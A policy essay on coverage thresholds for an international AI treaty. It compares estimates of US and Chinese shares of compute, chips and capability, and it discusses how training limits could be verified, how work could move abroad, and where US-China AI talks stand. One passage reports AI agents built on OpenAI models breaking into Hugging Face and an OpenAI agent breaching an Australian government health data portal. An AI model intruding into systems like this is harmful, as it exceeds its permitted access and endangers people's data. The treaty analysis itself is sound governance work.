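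A widely quoted estimate from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75 per cent of computing performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It is based on a list of some 500 systems, compiled mostly from company announcements and other public sources, which covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Pilz and colleagues thought the national shares were still broadly right. But Chinese owners stopped reporting to the main public ranking of supercomputers in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds.

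More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch published this estimate in October 2026 and updated the underlying data in November. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the estimate relied mainly on customs records and on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. This method should catch many chips that a list of known sites would miss. The estimate covers what each country has acquired since 2022 rather than what is running today, but capacity has grown so fast that older chips make little difference.

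The American share of new compute is also rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch's data.

Measured coverage depends on the unit. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but only about 10 per cent of the compute because it relies more on weaker chips. Raw compute is an imperfect unit too, since a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

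The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government institute, credits China with about 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States with 31 per cent, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). CAICT's figure for China is nearly four times Epoch's, which may be because CAICT counts a wider range of equipment. China could cite CAICT as an official source for the higher share.

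Another option is to measure how much power each country's AI data centres can draw. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) found 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. Published building plans would raise the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 per cent in the United States, 5 per cent in China and 3 per cent in the United Kingdom. Power lines and cooling plants are hard to hide, but this measure gives extra weight to countries with inefficient chips.

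A state can raise its share of compute by buying chips or by declaring chips it had not disclosed. The United States can also change China's share through export licences. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that it approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, although many had not shipped. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the licensing rule could allow up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia's H200. The H200 has about the same raw speed as the H100, so a million H200s would equal about 6 per cent of Stanford's world total.

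### Chips and the machines that make them

American companies design most AI chips, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea do most of the manufacturing. Some subsidised American plants have also begun production, according to the paper. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI chips.

At almost any threshold, Taiwan would be indispensable if negotiators counted chips by place of manufacture, and the United States would be if they counted by designer. More than 95 per cent of the world's AI chips come from American designers, according to a University of Oxford analysis described in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If negotiators instead counted the extreme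 ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Dutch share would be 100 per cent, because only ASML of the Netherlands sells them.

Epoch AI updated its *AI chip sales* page in November 2026, using company accounts and disclosures. The page covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply most of the world's AI compute, but leaves out smaller designers. A separate Epoch AI series tracks wafers, packaging and memory up to the end of 2025. Ordinary trade statistics are less useful because customs codes group AI chips with all other processors and controllers, as World Trade Atlas points out.

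A state would find it hard to change its share of chip production quickly, since a chip factory takes years to build. But measuring coverage by production would give weight to the states that could cut off the supply of chips rather than those that would have to accept limits on using them. China, which comes second in compute, would count for very little, and much would depend on Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not want it to sign a treaty as a state.

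### Developers and models above a training line

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch's data to count models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and assigns each to the country of its main developer. Its figures for 2026 were incomplete when last updated in May. Training at that level can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, so the count includes many models far from the frontier.

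A treaty would probably set the threshold much higher, where there are few models and each one has more effect on a country's share. American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record in early 2025, or 72 per cent, according to Pilz and colleagues. A single new model on a list of that length would change a country's share by up to four percentage points.

A count of models also gives a model just above the compute threshold the same weight as one that took a hundred times more compute. Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database, dividing a multinational model's compute equally between its countries, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. However, many companies do not disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

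A government could increase its share by encouraging its companies to release several versions of one large model. A company could avoid being counted by keeping each training run just under the threshold or by moving its headquarters.

### Measured capability

Private firms and universities test new models within days of release, so capability figures are the most current. They cover only models that outsiders can use, and a company may keep its best model to itself. El Correo Gallego's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026) reported in June that of the twenty highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, ten were American, nine Chinese and one French.

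Test scores cannot be added up to calculate shares, as tonnes or dollars can. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464 in a March 2026 ranking based on users' preferences. The American score is 50.7 per cent of the sum of the two, but that percentage does not measure the United States' share of the world's AI capability. Negotiators could count the models above a certain score, but the shares would then depend on the score they chose and on how many versions each company released.

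The results also depend on what the test measures. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities, even though its developer ranks highly on public leaderboards. Companies can also tune their models to do well on particular tests.

### A worked threshold

By Pilz and colleagues' figures, an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold must include both the United States and China, since each has more than 10 per cent. An agreement with an 80 per cent threshold could leave out China but not the United States, since all the states except China have 85 per cent between them. The table shows the same test for these two states on other measures.

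| Measure | US (%) | China (%) | Others (%) | Indispensable at 90% | Indispensable at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | Both | US only |
| Compute acquired, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72 | 10 | 18 | US; China on the line | US only |
| Planned AI power capacity, 2030 | 73 | 5 | 22 | US only | US only |
| CAICT's "intelligent computing capacity" | 31 | 39 | 30 | Both | Both |
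| Twenty highest-scoring models, June 2026 | 50 | 45 | 5 | Both | Both |

On the newer compute figures, the United States and China together have 82 per cent, so they would need other states to reach a 90 per cent threshold. If China stayed out, every other state with AI chips would have to join. At 80 per cent, the United States could start the agreement without China if it were joined by states that hold 8 of the remaining 18 points. At 70 per cent, it could start the agreement alone, unless the treaty also required a minimum number of states, as Montreal and Kyoto did.

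If the treaty counted the top twenty models instead, China would keep its veto at any threshold above 55 per cent. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to prefer a capability test, while an American negotiator who wanted the option of going ahead without China would prefer a compute test.

China's ability to block an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold may also depend on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, including 1.3 million that China made or imported legally. The legal chips are about 8 per cent of Stanford's world total of 17.1 million, and legal and smuggled chips together are about 12 per cent. On the middle estimate, China would therefore have a veto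 only if the smuggled chips counted. Counting them would give China about 9 per cent at the low end of the smuggling range, still too little for a veto, and about 17 per cent at the high end. To claim the larger share, China would have to declare chips that American investigators are trying to trace.

### Owner, host and user

A data centre may stand in one state, belong to a company from another and serve a developer from a third. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts. American companies will help to run it, and OpenAI is due to use a 1-gigawatt section, according to a table of computing clusters published by Epoch AI. That section would add to the Emirati share if the treaty counted by location and to the American share if it counted by user. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner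 of TikTok, has used 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. Those chips would count towards Malaysia's share by location or China's by user.

Epoch AI's customs-based estimates count AI chips by location, whereas the database described in its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts them by owner. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, and Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the ones they train on.

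The choice between counting compute by user and by location could decide whether a state has a veto. Suppose China hosts 9 per cent of the world's compute and Chinese companies rent another 3 per cent abroad. At a threshold of 90 per cent, China is indispensable if the treaty counts by user, but not if it counts by location.

The best rule for assigning data centres to states depends on what the treaty requires governments to do. If they have to inspect data centres, each one should count towards the host state's share, since that state's officials can enter the building or cut off the power. If they have to license developers, the user's home state has more control. The owner's government can order its companies to refuse a customer, including one abroad. Counting a data centre once for each of these states would push the total above 100 per cent, so the treaty would need either a single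 rule or separate thresholds for hosts and developers.

Records of use are the weakest measure of coverage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including remote access, but warns that nobody can give a narrow range. A January 2026 US rule requires exporters seeking certain chip licences to identify their customers' remote users in listed countries, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). This will give the US government a partial record that other governments cannot check.

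### How coverage decays

Coverage of AI could fall much faster than the technology agreement's product lists went out of date. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grows at that rate and no chips retire, chips added since the treaty started will provide 60 per cent of it after one year and 84 per cent after two. If participants begin with 90 per cent of the world's compute but buy only 70 per cent of the new chips, because the limits have pushed some training elsewhere, their coverage will fall to 78 per cent after one year and 73 per cent after two.

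In 2025 Epoch's table of clusters listed planned sites of 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, 3 in South Korea, 1.5 in Saudi Arabia and 1 each in France and India. Together these would come to 11.5 gigawatts, not far below the 13.8 that the whole world had in 2024. Companies may never build some of them, and American developers will use part of the rest, so new sites do not always mean new developers. Mistral, a French company that is due to use the French site, made the only model in the June top twenty from outside the United States and China.

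China's future share is even less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that it will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031, in which case an agreement could not reach 90 per cent coverage without China. Based on the building plans in the table, its share would be only 5 per cent in 2030. That figure probably leaves out a good deal, because China discloses little about its plans, which is why the Federal Reserve omitted China from its own chart of planned clusters.

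Better training methods also reduce coverage, because they let a developer get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, so a limit set at 10²⁶ would no longer apply to it. A state that had too little compute to matter when the agreement began could then train a model of the same capability.

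The actual rate is hard to establish. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. But a small model trained for longer can use as much compute as a larger one, so the saving in training compute may have been far less than 90-fold.

The American lead over China in AI capability is much smaller than its lead in hardware would suggest. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress in which the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That advantage alone would imply a capability lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

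Many Chinese developers also release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The 6.5-month figure is therefore a rough guide to how long a capability takes to reach countries that could not have trained such a model themselves. If treaty participants stopped advancing, outsiders would have no stronger models to learn from and might catch up more slowly. But a treaty could not recall weights already downloaded, and compute shares do not show who has copies.

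### Who could do the counting

Epoch AI already does much of this work and publishes its data. Its estimates have wide ranges, which are acceptable in research but a poor basis for deciding whether a treaty has taken effect. China also might not accept figures from an American organisation. Commercial analysts sell subscribers access to more detailed databases but usually don't explain their methods.

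Governments could collect better figures themselves. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report their largest AI supercomputers and total capacity, and that they gather intelligence on other countries' compute, which could help verify an international agreement. Relying only on states' own declarations would be risky, since a state might overstate its capacity before the threshold test to gain a veto and understate it afterwards to avoid limits.

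An international secretariat could check declarations against chip deliveries, starting with those from TSMC, whose factories make so many of the chips. It would then have to follow the chips through resale, where official records can disagree badly. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Without inspections, the secretariat could not tell which figure was right or where the chips were.

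Negotiators could instead write each state's share into the treaty, as they did for Kyoto. Before anyone signed, they would have to settle the difference between CAICT's figure of 39 per cent for China's share and Epoch's figure of 10 per cent. They would also have to move quickly. If ratification took two years and compute kept growing at its present rate, the agreed shares would be based on only about a sixth of the compute in use when the treaty took effect.

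## Would a coverage threshold work for limits on AI?

The Information Technology Agreement worked with about a tenth of world trade in its products outside it. Even if governments could agree on how to measure AI capacity, they would still have to ask whether a limit on AI could work with a tenth of that capacity outside. The case for a coverage threshold rests on six premises:

1. A few states hold nearly all frontier capability.
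2. Those states can check one another's compliance well enough.
3. The share left outside does little harm.
4. Companies will not move the limited activity to outsiders.
5. Participants can persuade outsiders to join, or keep them from getting the means.
6. The indispensable states would accept the limit.

How many of these conditions must hold depends on the limit. An agreement to report accidents can work even if most of them don't, while a halt to a type of training needs nearly all of them.

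### What published proposals require

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI agreement that takes effect once its members account for a stated share of the world's compute, or of any other measure of AI capacity. The many thresholds in the literature are instead amounts of training compute above which a developer needs permission or may not train at all. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals whose thresholds for regulating models range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

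The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than some published models have already used. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

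The draft refers to its entry into force, but its closing articles, which cover amendment, duration and withdrawal, set no condition for it. Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, so in effect they propose a list of two named states. Those two would form the agreement's first Executive Council, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow.

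Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold and let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their summary of the treaty doesn't specify what number or share of states would have to join for it to take effect.

A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others would create an international organisation to certify states whose AI rules meet its standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The scheme could begin without a treaty, and it needs no formal threshold because states would qualify one at a time. But the trade restrictions would have little effect on uncertified states until some large markets had joined, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

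### How long capability will stay in a few states

The United States and China together have most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the highest-scoring models, a concentration that few other industries match.

But a treaty has to last, and other countries want to catch up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for joint development by "bridge powers", citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Better training methods also help latecomers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, faster than the halving assumed in the earlier example.

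Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both AI training and research on AI methods. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective.

Concentration also makes a share-based threshold of little use. In 1997 it did not much matter which South-East Asian exporters made up the missing few per cent of trade. In AI, a threshold high enough to require China is mostly a roundabout way of naming China. A lower threshold would let the United States and its partners start without their nearest rival, but they would have little reason to halt their own training on those terms.

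### Checking compliance

A company charged an unlawful tariff finds out at customs. But a developer may train a prohibited model without anyone outside the data centre noticing, so inspectors have to look for violations.

Large sites are fairly easy to find. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 7 megawatts. Investigators can also use chip makers' sales records and interview the people who build and run data centres.

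Small sites are harder to detect. The MIRI draft requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so an illegal run below the limit would be very slow. But if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a job that needs 10,000 chips today will need only about 370 chips in three years. A site that small could probably pass for an ordinary office or warehouse.

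Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, lets a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. This would remove the veto, but it might also make the two countries unwilling to sign.

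Rules on safety testing pose a different problem, because governments can check whether a company ran a test more easily than they can tell what the result means. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. For incident reporting, governments first need reports from their own companies. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says that both the United States and China would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

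Verification therefore looks feasible for large training runs, at least for a few years. It would be much less reliable against a government that had prepared to hide a small run.

### What one outsider can do

In a tariff agreement, the damage from free riding grows with the outsiders' share of trade, as in Ludema and Mayda's model. An agreement that covers 90 per cent of trade therefore delivers most of the benefit of one that covers all of it.

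A coverage threshold is a share of the world's compute, but training a model takes an absolute amount. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so an agreement with 90 per cent coverage would leave 1.71 million outside. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, about 8,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of world compute (%) | Coverage needed to leave fewer outside (%) |
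|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 0.05 | 99.95 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.005 | 99.995 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.0005 | 99.9995 |

At 90 per cent coverage, outsiders would have enough chips for more than 200 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Their actual position would be weaker than this suggests, because the chips would be spread over many countries and companies, and most of their owners would lack the staff, the data or the wish to train such a model. Even so, 99.95 per cent coverage is far higher than anything negotiators have attempted in trade.

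Scher and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why a treaty has to track down existing chips. They argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. A fixed percentage also becomes less protective over time. If world compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and coverage stays at 90 per cent, outsiders will have 2.5 times as many chips.

The number of capable outsiders may matter more than their combined share. Suppose each developer outside a treaty has a one-in-ten chance of training a prohibited model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent with ten such developers, 41 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. Bringing in nine of the ten would make the treaty much safer, even if all nine were small and coverage hardly changed. Admitting a country whose data centres only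 run other people's models could raise coverage by several percentage points without making the treaty any safer.

The real disagreement is over how bad a single violation would be. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built outside the AI treaty would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so they do not consider the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty good enough. They accept that it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. If they are right about the danger, a halt that binds nine out of ten developers will probably fail in the end.

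People who worry more about criminals misusing AI, or about accidents in widely used systems, can reasonably disagree. In their view, each dangerous model does its own damage, so a treaty that prevents most of these models prevents most of the harm. The case for partial coverage depends a good deal on how likely and how near a loss of human control is, and Scholefield and colleagues note that experts are divided on both.

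Even on the pessimistic view, an incomplete agreement can buy time. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did. Neither is enough for them, because they want a halt that could last for decades. But a government that expected safety researchers to need eighteen months would consider the joint pause long enough.

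These estimates are rough. They start from a comparison of countries' models in 2025, and matching an existing model is easier than building one that nobody has built. On the other hand, researchers who lost their jobs in a pause might take what they know to a country outside it.

### Limits that work with partial coverage

| Limit | Effect if one capable state stays out | Participation needed |
|---|---|---|
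| Reporting serious incidents | Participants still warn one another | Two states are enough to begin |
| Testing models before release | Most models still get tested, but outsiders can release theirs sooner | States whose companies supply most users |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals | Fails for any such model the outsider publishes or loses | Every state with such models |
| Slowing development to gain time | Lasts until the outsider catches up | All states near the frontier |
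| Halting a class of training | May fail completely | Nearly every capable state and company |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to start without a coverage threshold. VOA mentions that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Australia could have used a prompt warning whether or not, say, Brazil had joined a reporting scheme. A government that shares such a warning risks little beyond some embarrassment and possibly the exposure of some secrets. Like the good regulatory practice that Hoekman and Sabel discuss, reporting can start with a small group of countries, and a coverage threshold would only delay it.

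Testing is a bigger burden on companies. If a safety test takes three months, a developer in a participating country will worry that a competitor elsewhere will reach customers first. It will worry less if its main competitors face the same delay, so governments have a reason to bring the rule into force only once countries covering enough of the market have joined. A few outsiders with a small share of customers would do limited harm, much as in the technology agreement. Of the limits in the table, testing fits the trade model best, although a threshold based on the share of users or sales would make more sense than one based on the share of chips.

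A coverage threshold is poorly suited to a halt on AI development. It lets the treaty take effect once the countries outside it are small, but even one small country that continues development may be enough to defeat the halt.

### Moving the work abroad

Chinese companies already rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule to stop them. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures.

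The rule suggests that relocation is a practical problem and that a state that controls the supply of chips can make relocation harder. But a company can look for a sixth country. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule would not stop an American developer from moving a training run abroad to escape a limit at home. Treaty participants would have to restrain their own companies too.

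Scher and colleagues deal with relocation by making each state responsible for any part of a prohibited activity that takes place under its jurisdiction. They give the example of a company in one country that employs a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. Any of the three countries that has joined the agreement has to stop its part. A developer that wanted to avoid the limits entirely would have to move its headquarters, staff and computing to countries outside the agreement.

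People can move more quickly than chips and power stations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. An outsider might need to recruit just a few dozen of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments worried that weapons scientists would be recruited in the same way, and in 1994 they set up a centre to keep those scientists employed on peaceful work. A halt on AI training would probably need a similar programme, and it would have to pay higher salaries.

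Relocation is less of a problem for testing requirements. Participants could require a test for every model sold in their markets, wherever the developer trained it, and a company that moved abroad would avoid the test only by giving up those customers.

### Bringing outsiders in, or keeping them from the means

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctions would be used if these incentives failed. Only parties could own or operate the chips and chip-making equipment that might lead to superintelligence. This resembles the Montreal Protocol, except that its parties mainly refused to buy from outsiders, while parties to this agreement would refuse to supply them.

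A coverage threshold could work well against countries that cannot make their own chips, provided that the states in the supply chain take part. A threshold based on installed compute does not ensure that they will. The Netherlands has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines but would add little to the coverage, and Taiwan would have difficulty signing because of its diplomatic status. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest the same kind of arrangement for AI.

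Denying chips to a large outsider is harder. The United States restricts chip sales to China, but China has kept producing models close to the best American ones. The restrictions also change with politics. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). HeadTopics reports that the same week President Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

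Trager's trade restrictions would put pressure on countries whose companies want to export AI products. They would put less pressure on a government that wanted a model for its army or intelligence service, since it would not be looking for foreign customers.

As a last resort, the MIRI draft authorises cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Parties would agree not to retaliate for measured action of this kind, but countries outside the treaty would not have promised this, and some of them might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat is more likely to deter if it is stated openly. That may be so, but no such threat has been needed in trade, where India could decline to join the 2015 expansion and still benefit from its tariff cuts.

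Participants can probably keep most small states from reaching the frontier of AI for some time. They have no comparable way to deal with a large state that stays out, so the treaty depends heavily on the American and Chinese governments.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments have been talking about AI throughout 2026 but have not agreed to anything that would limit training. In May, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said they were aiming for a "protocol", particularly one that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

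Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements in its account of the summit, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

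On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

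The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both men had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders disagreed about much else, including American controls on chips, but expected to meet again in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

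Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In remarks quoted by VOA, he said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. Still, the dialogue resembles the opening steps of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which begins with declarations and moves on to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training come only in the third stage, and many governments have set up hotlines with rivals without going any further.

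A threshold could help with one of the obstacles, which is that governments don't want to accept a limit before others do. Suppose each of two governments values the outcome at 3 if both accept a limit and at 2 if neither does. If only one accepts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, so neither will go first. If the treaty takes effect only when both have accepted, a government that signs early doesn't risk being bound alone, and the choice is between 3 and 2. Both should then sign, although each would still be tempted to cheat later.

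Now suppose one of them is ahead and values an unrestricted race at 4. It will refuse the limit at any threshold, because it prefers the race to a limit that also binds its rival. Trump's public position looks closer to this case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, and they rely on leaders coming to see the race itself as a danger. Xi's position seems closer to the first case, but the state behind in the race has more to gain from a freeze, and he has not had to say which Chinese projects he would stop.

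### States without a say

Most countries have no frontier developers and very little compute. A threshold based on capacity would give them almost no influence over whether a treaty takes effect, even though the treaty could restrict their access to chips and its failure would harm them along with everyone else. India made a related complaint at the WTO, but it could ignore the e-commerce rules. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would deny advanced chips to any country that stayed out.

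Governments that joined would have little more control over the agreement than those that stayed out. Under the draft, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it by consensus, so the United States and China could change every other party's obligations. Other governments could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly when the technology changes, and they expect some other powerful states to join it.

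*If Anyone Builds It* gives each party one vote in a general conference. Its council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it takes most decisions by majority. This is fairer to countries without AI companies, but the two states with nearly all the frontier developers could lose a vote on what those developers may do, which might be enough to keep them from joining.

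A treaty could use one rule for entry into force and another for later decisions. It could take effect once its members held a set share of the world's compute, and later decisions could require support from both a majority of parties and parties with most of the capacity, roughly as the Montreal Protocol did for tighter limits on CFCs. A double majority of this kind seems the most promising option, because giving influence only to states with large amounts of compute would encourage others to build data centres to gain influence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* already presents more weight in AI governance as one reason for countries to develop advanced systems together.

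### Four ways to write the condition

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that the United States acquired 72 per cent of recent compute, China 10 per cent and everyone else 18 per cent.

| Condition for the limits to apply | Who can block the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants have 80 per cent of compute | The United States | Could start without China |
| The United States and China have both accepted | Either of the two | Says nothing about other capable states |
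| Both have accepted, and participants have 90 per cent | Either of the two, or a group of others with more than 10 per cent | Still depends on disputed figures |
| Any of these, but the limits lapse if coverage falls below a set level | The same states as before | One departure, or growth abroad, could free everyone |

A condition based only on compute is attractive because it names no state, so no government has to concede a special status to another. In AI this is also a defect, because enough data centres in Europe and the Gulf could satisfy the condition without China, even though they would not make up for its absence.

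Naming the two leading states avoids arguments about statistics. The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force because some of the 44 states it names have not ratified it, but a list of two is much easier to satisfy. Drafters could also add a provision that the test ban lacks. If a named state had not accepted after, say, three years, the states that had accepted could meet and decide whether to go ahead, as the telecoms negotiators did in 1998.

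Requiring a minimum share as well as the named states would bring in some of the countries where training might otherwise move. The United States and China would supply 82 of the required 90 percentage points, and others would have to supply 8 of the remaining 18. No other state has more than 10 points on these figures, so none of them could hold up the treaty alone. This looks like the best of the four options for an agreement that slows development or requires testing. For a halt, negotiators would do better to name every state with a capable developer and set a ceiling on the number of unmonitored chips, since a percentage does not show how many of those chips remain.

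A lapse clause would protect a government whose rival left, but it could end the limits very soon. In the earlier example of decaying coverage, a clause set at 80 per cent would have done so within a year. It would also release every developer just as an outsider was catching up, which is when each participant would most want the others to hold back.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, make it hard to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them. They concede that such barriers are difficult to enforce, as North Korea showed, and mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. Either government seems unlikely to agree to that soon.

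A less drastic clause would require the parties to meet within weeks if coverage fell below the threshold. If the meeting failed, each party could suspend its limits after a fixed period of notice. China accepted a promise of talks in the 2015 technology agreement, where the worst outcome was some lost tariff revenue. But for an AI limit, China and the United States would probably both want a deadline for the talks.
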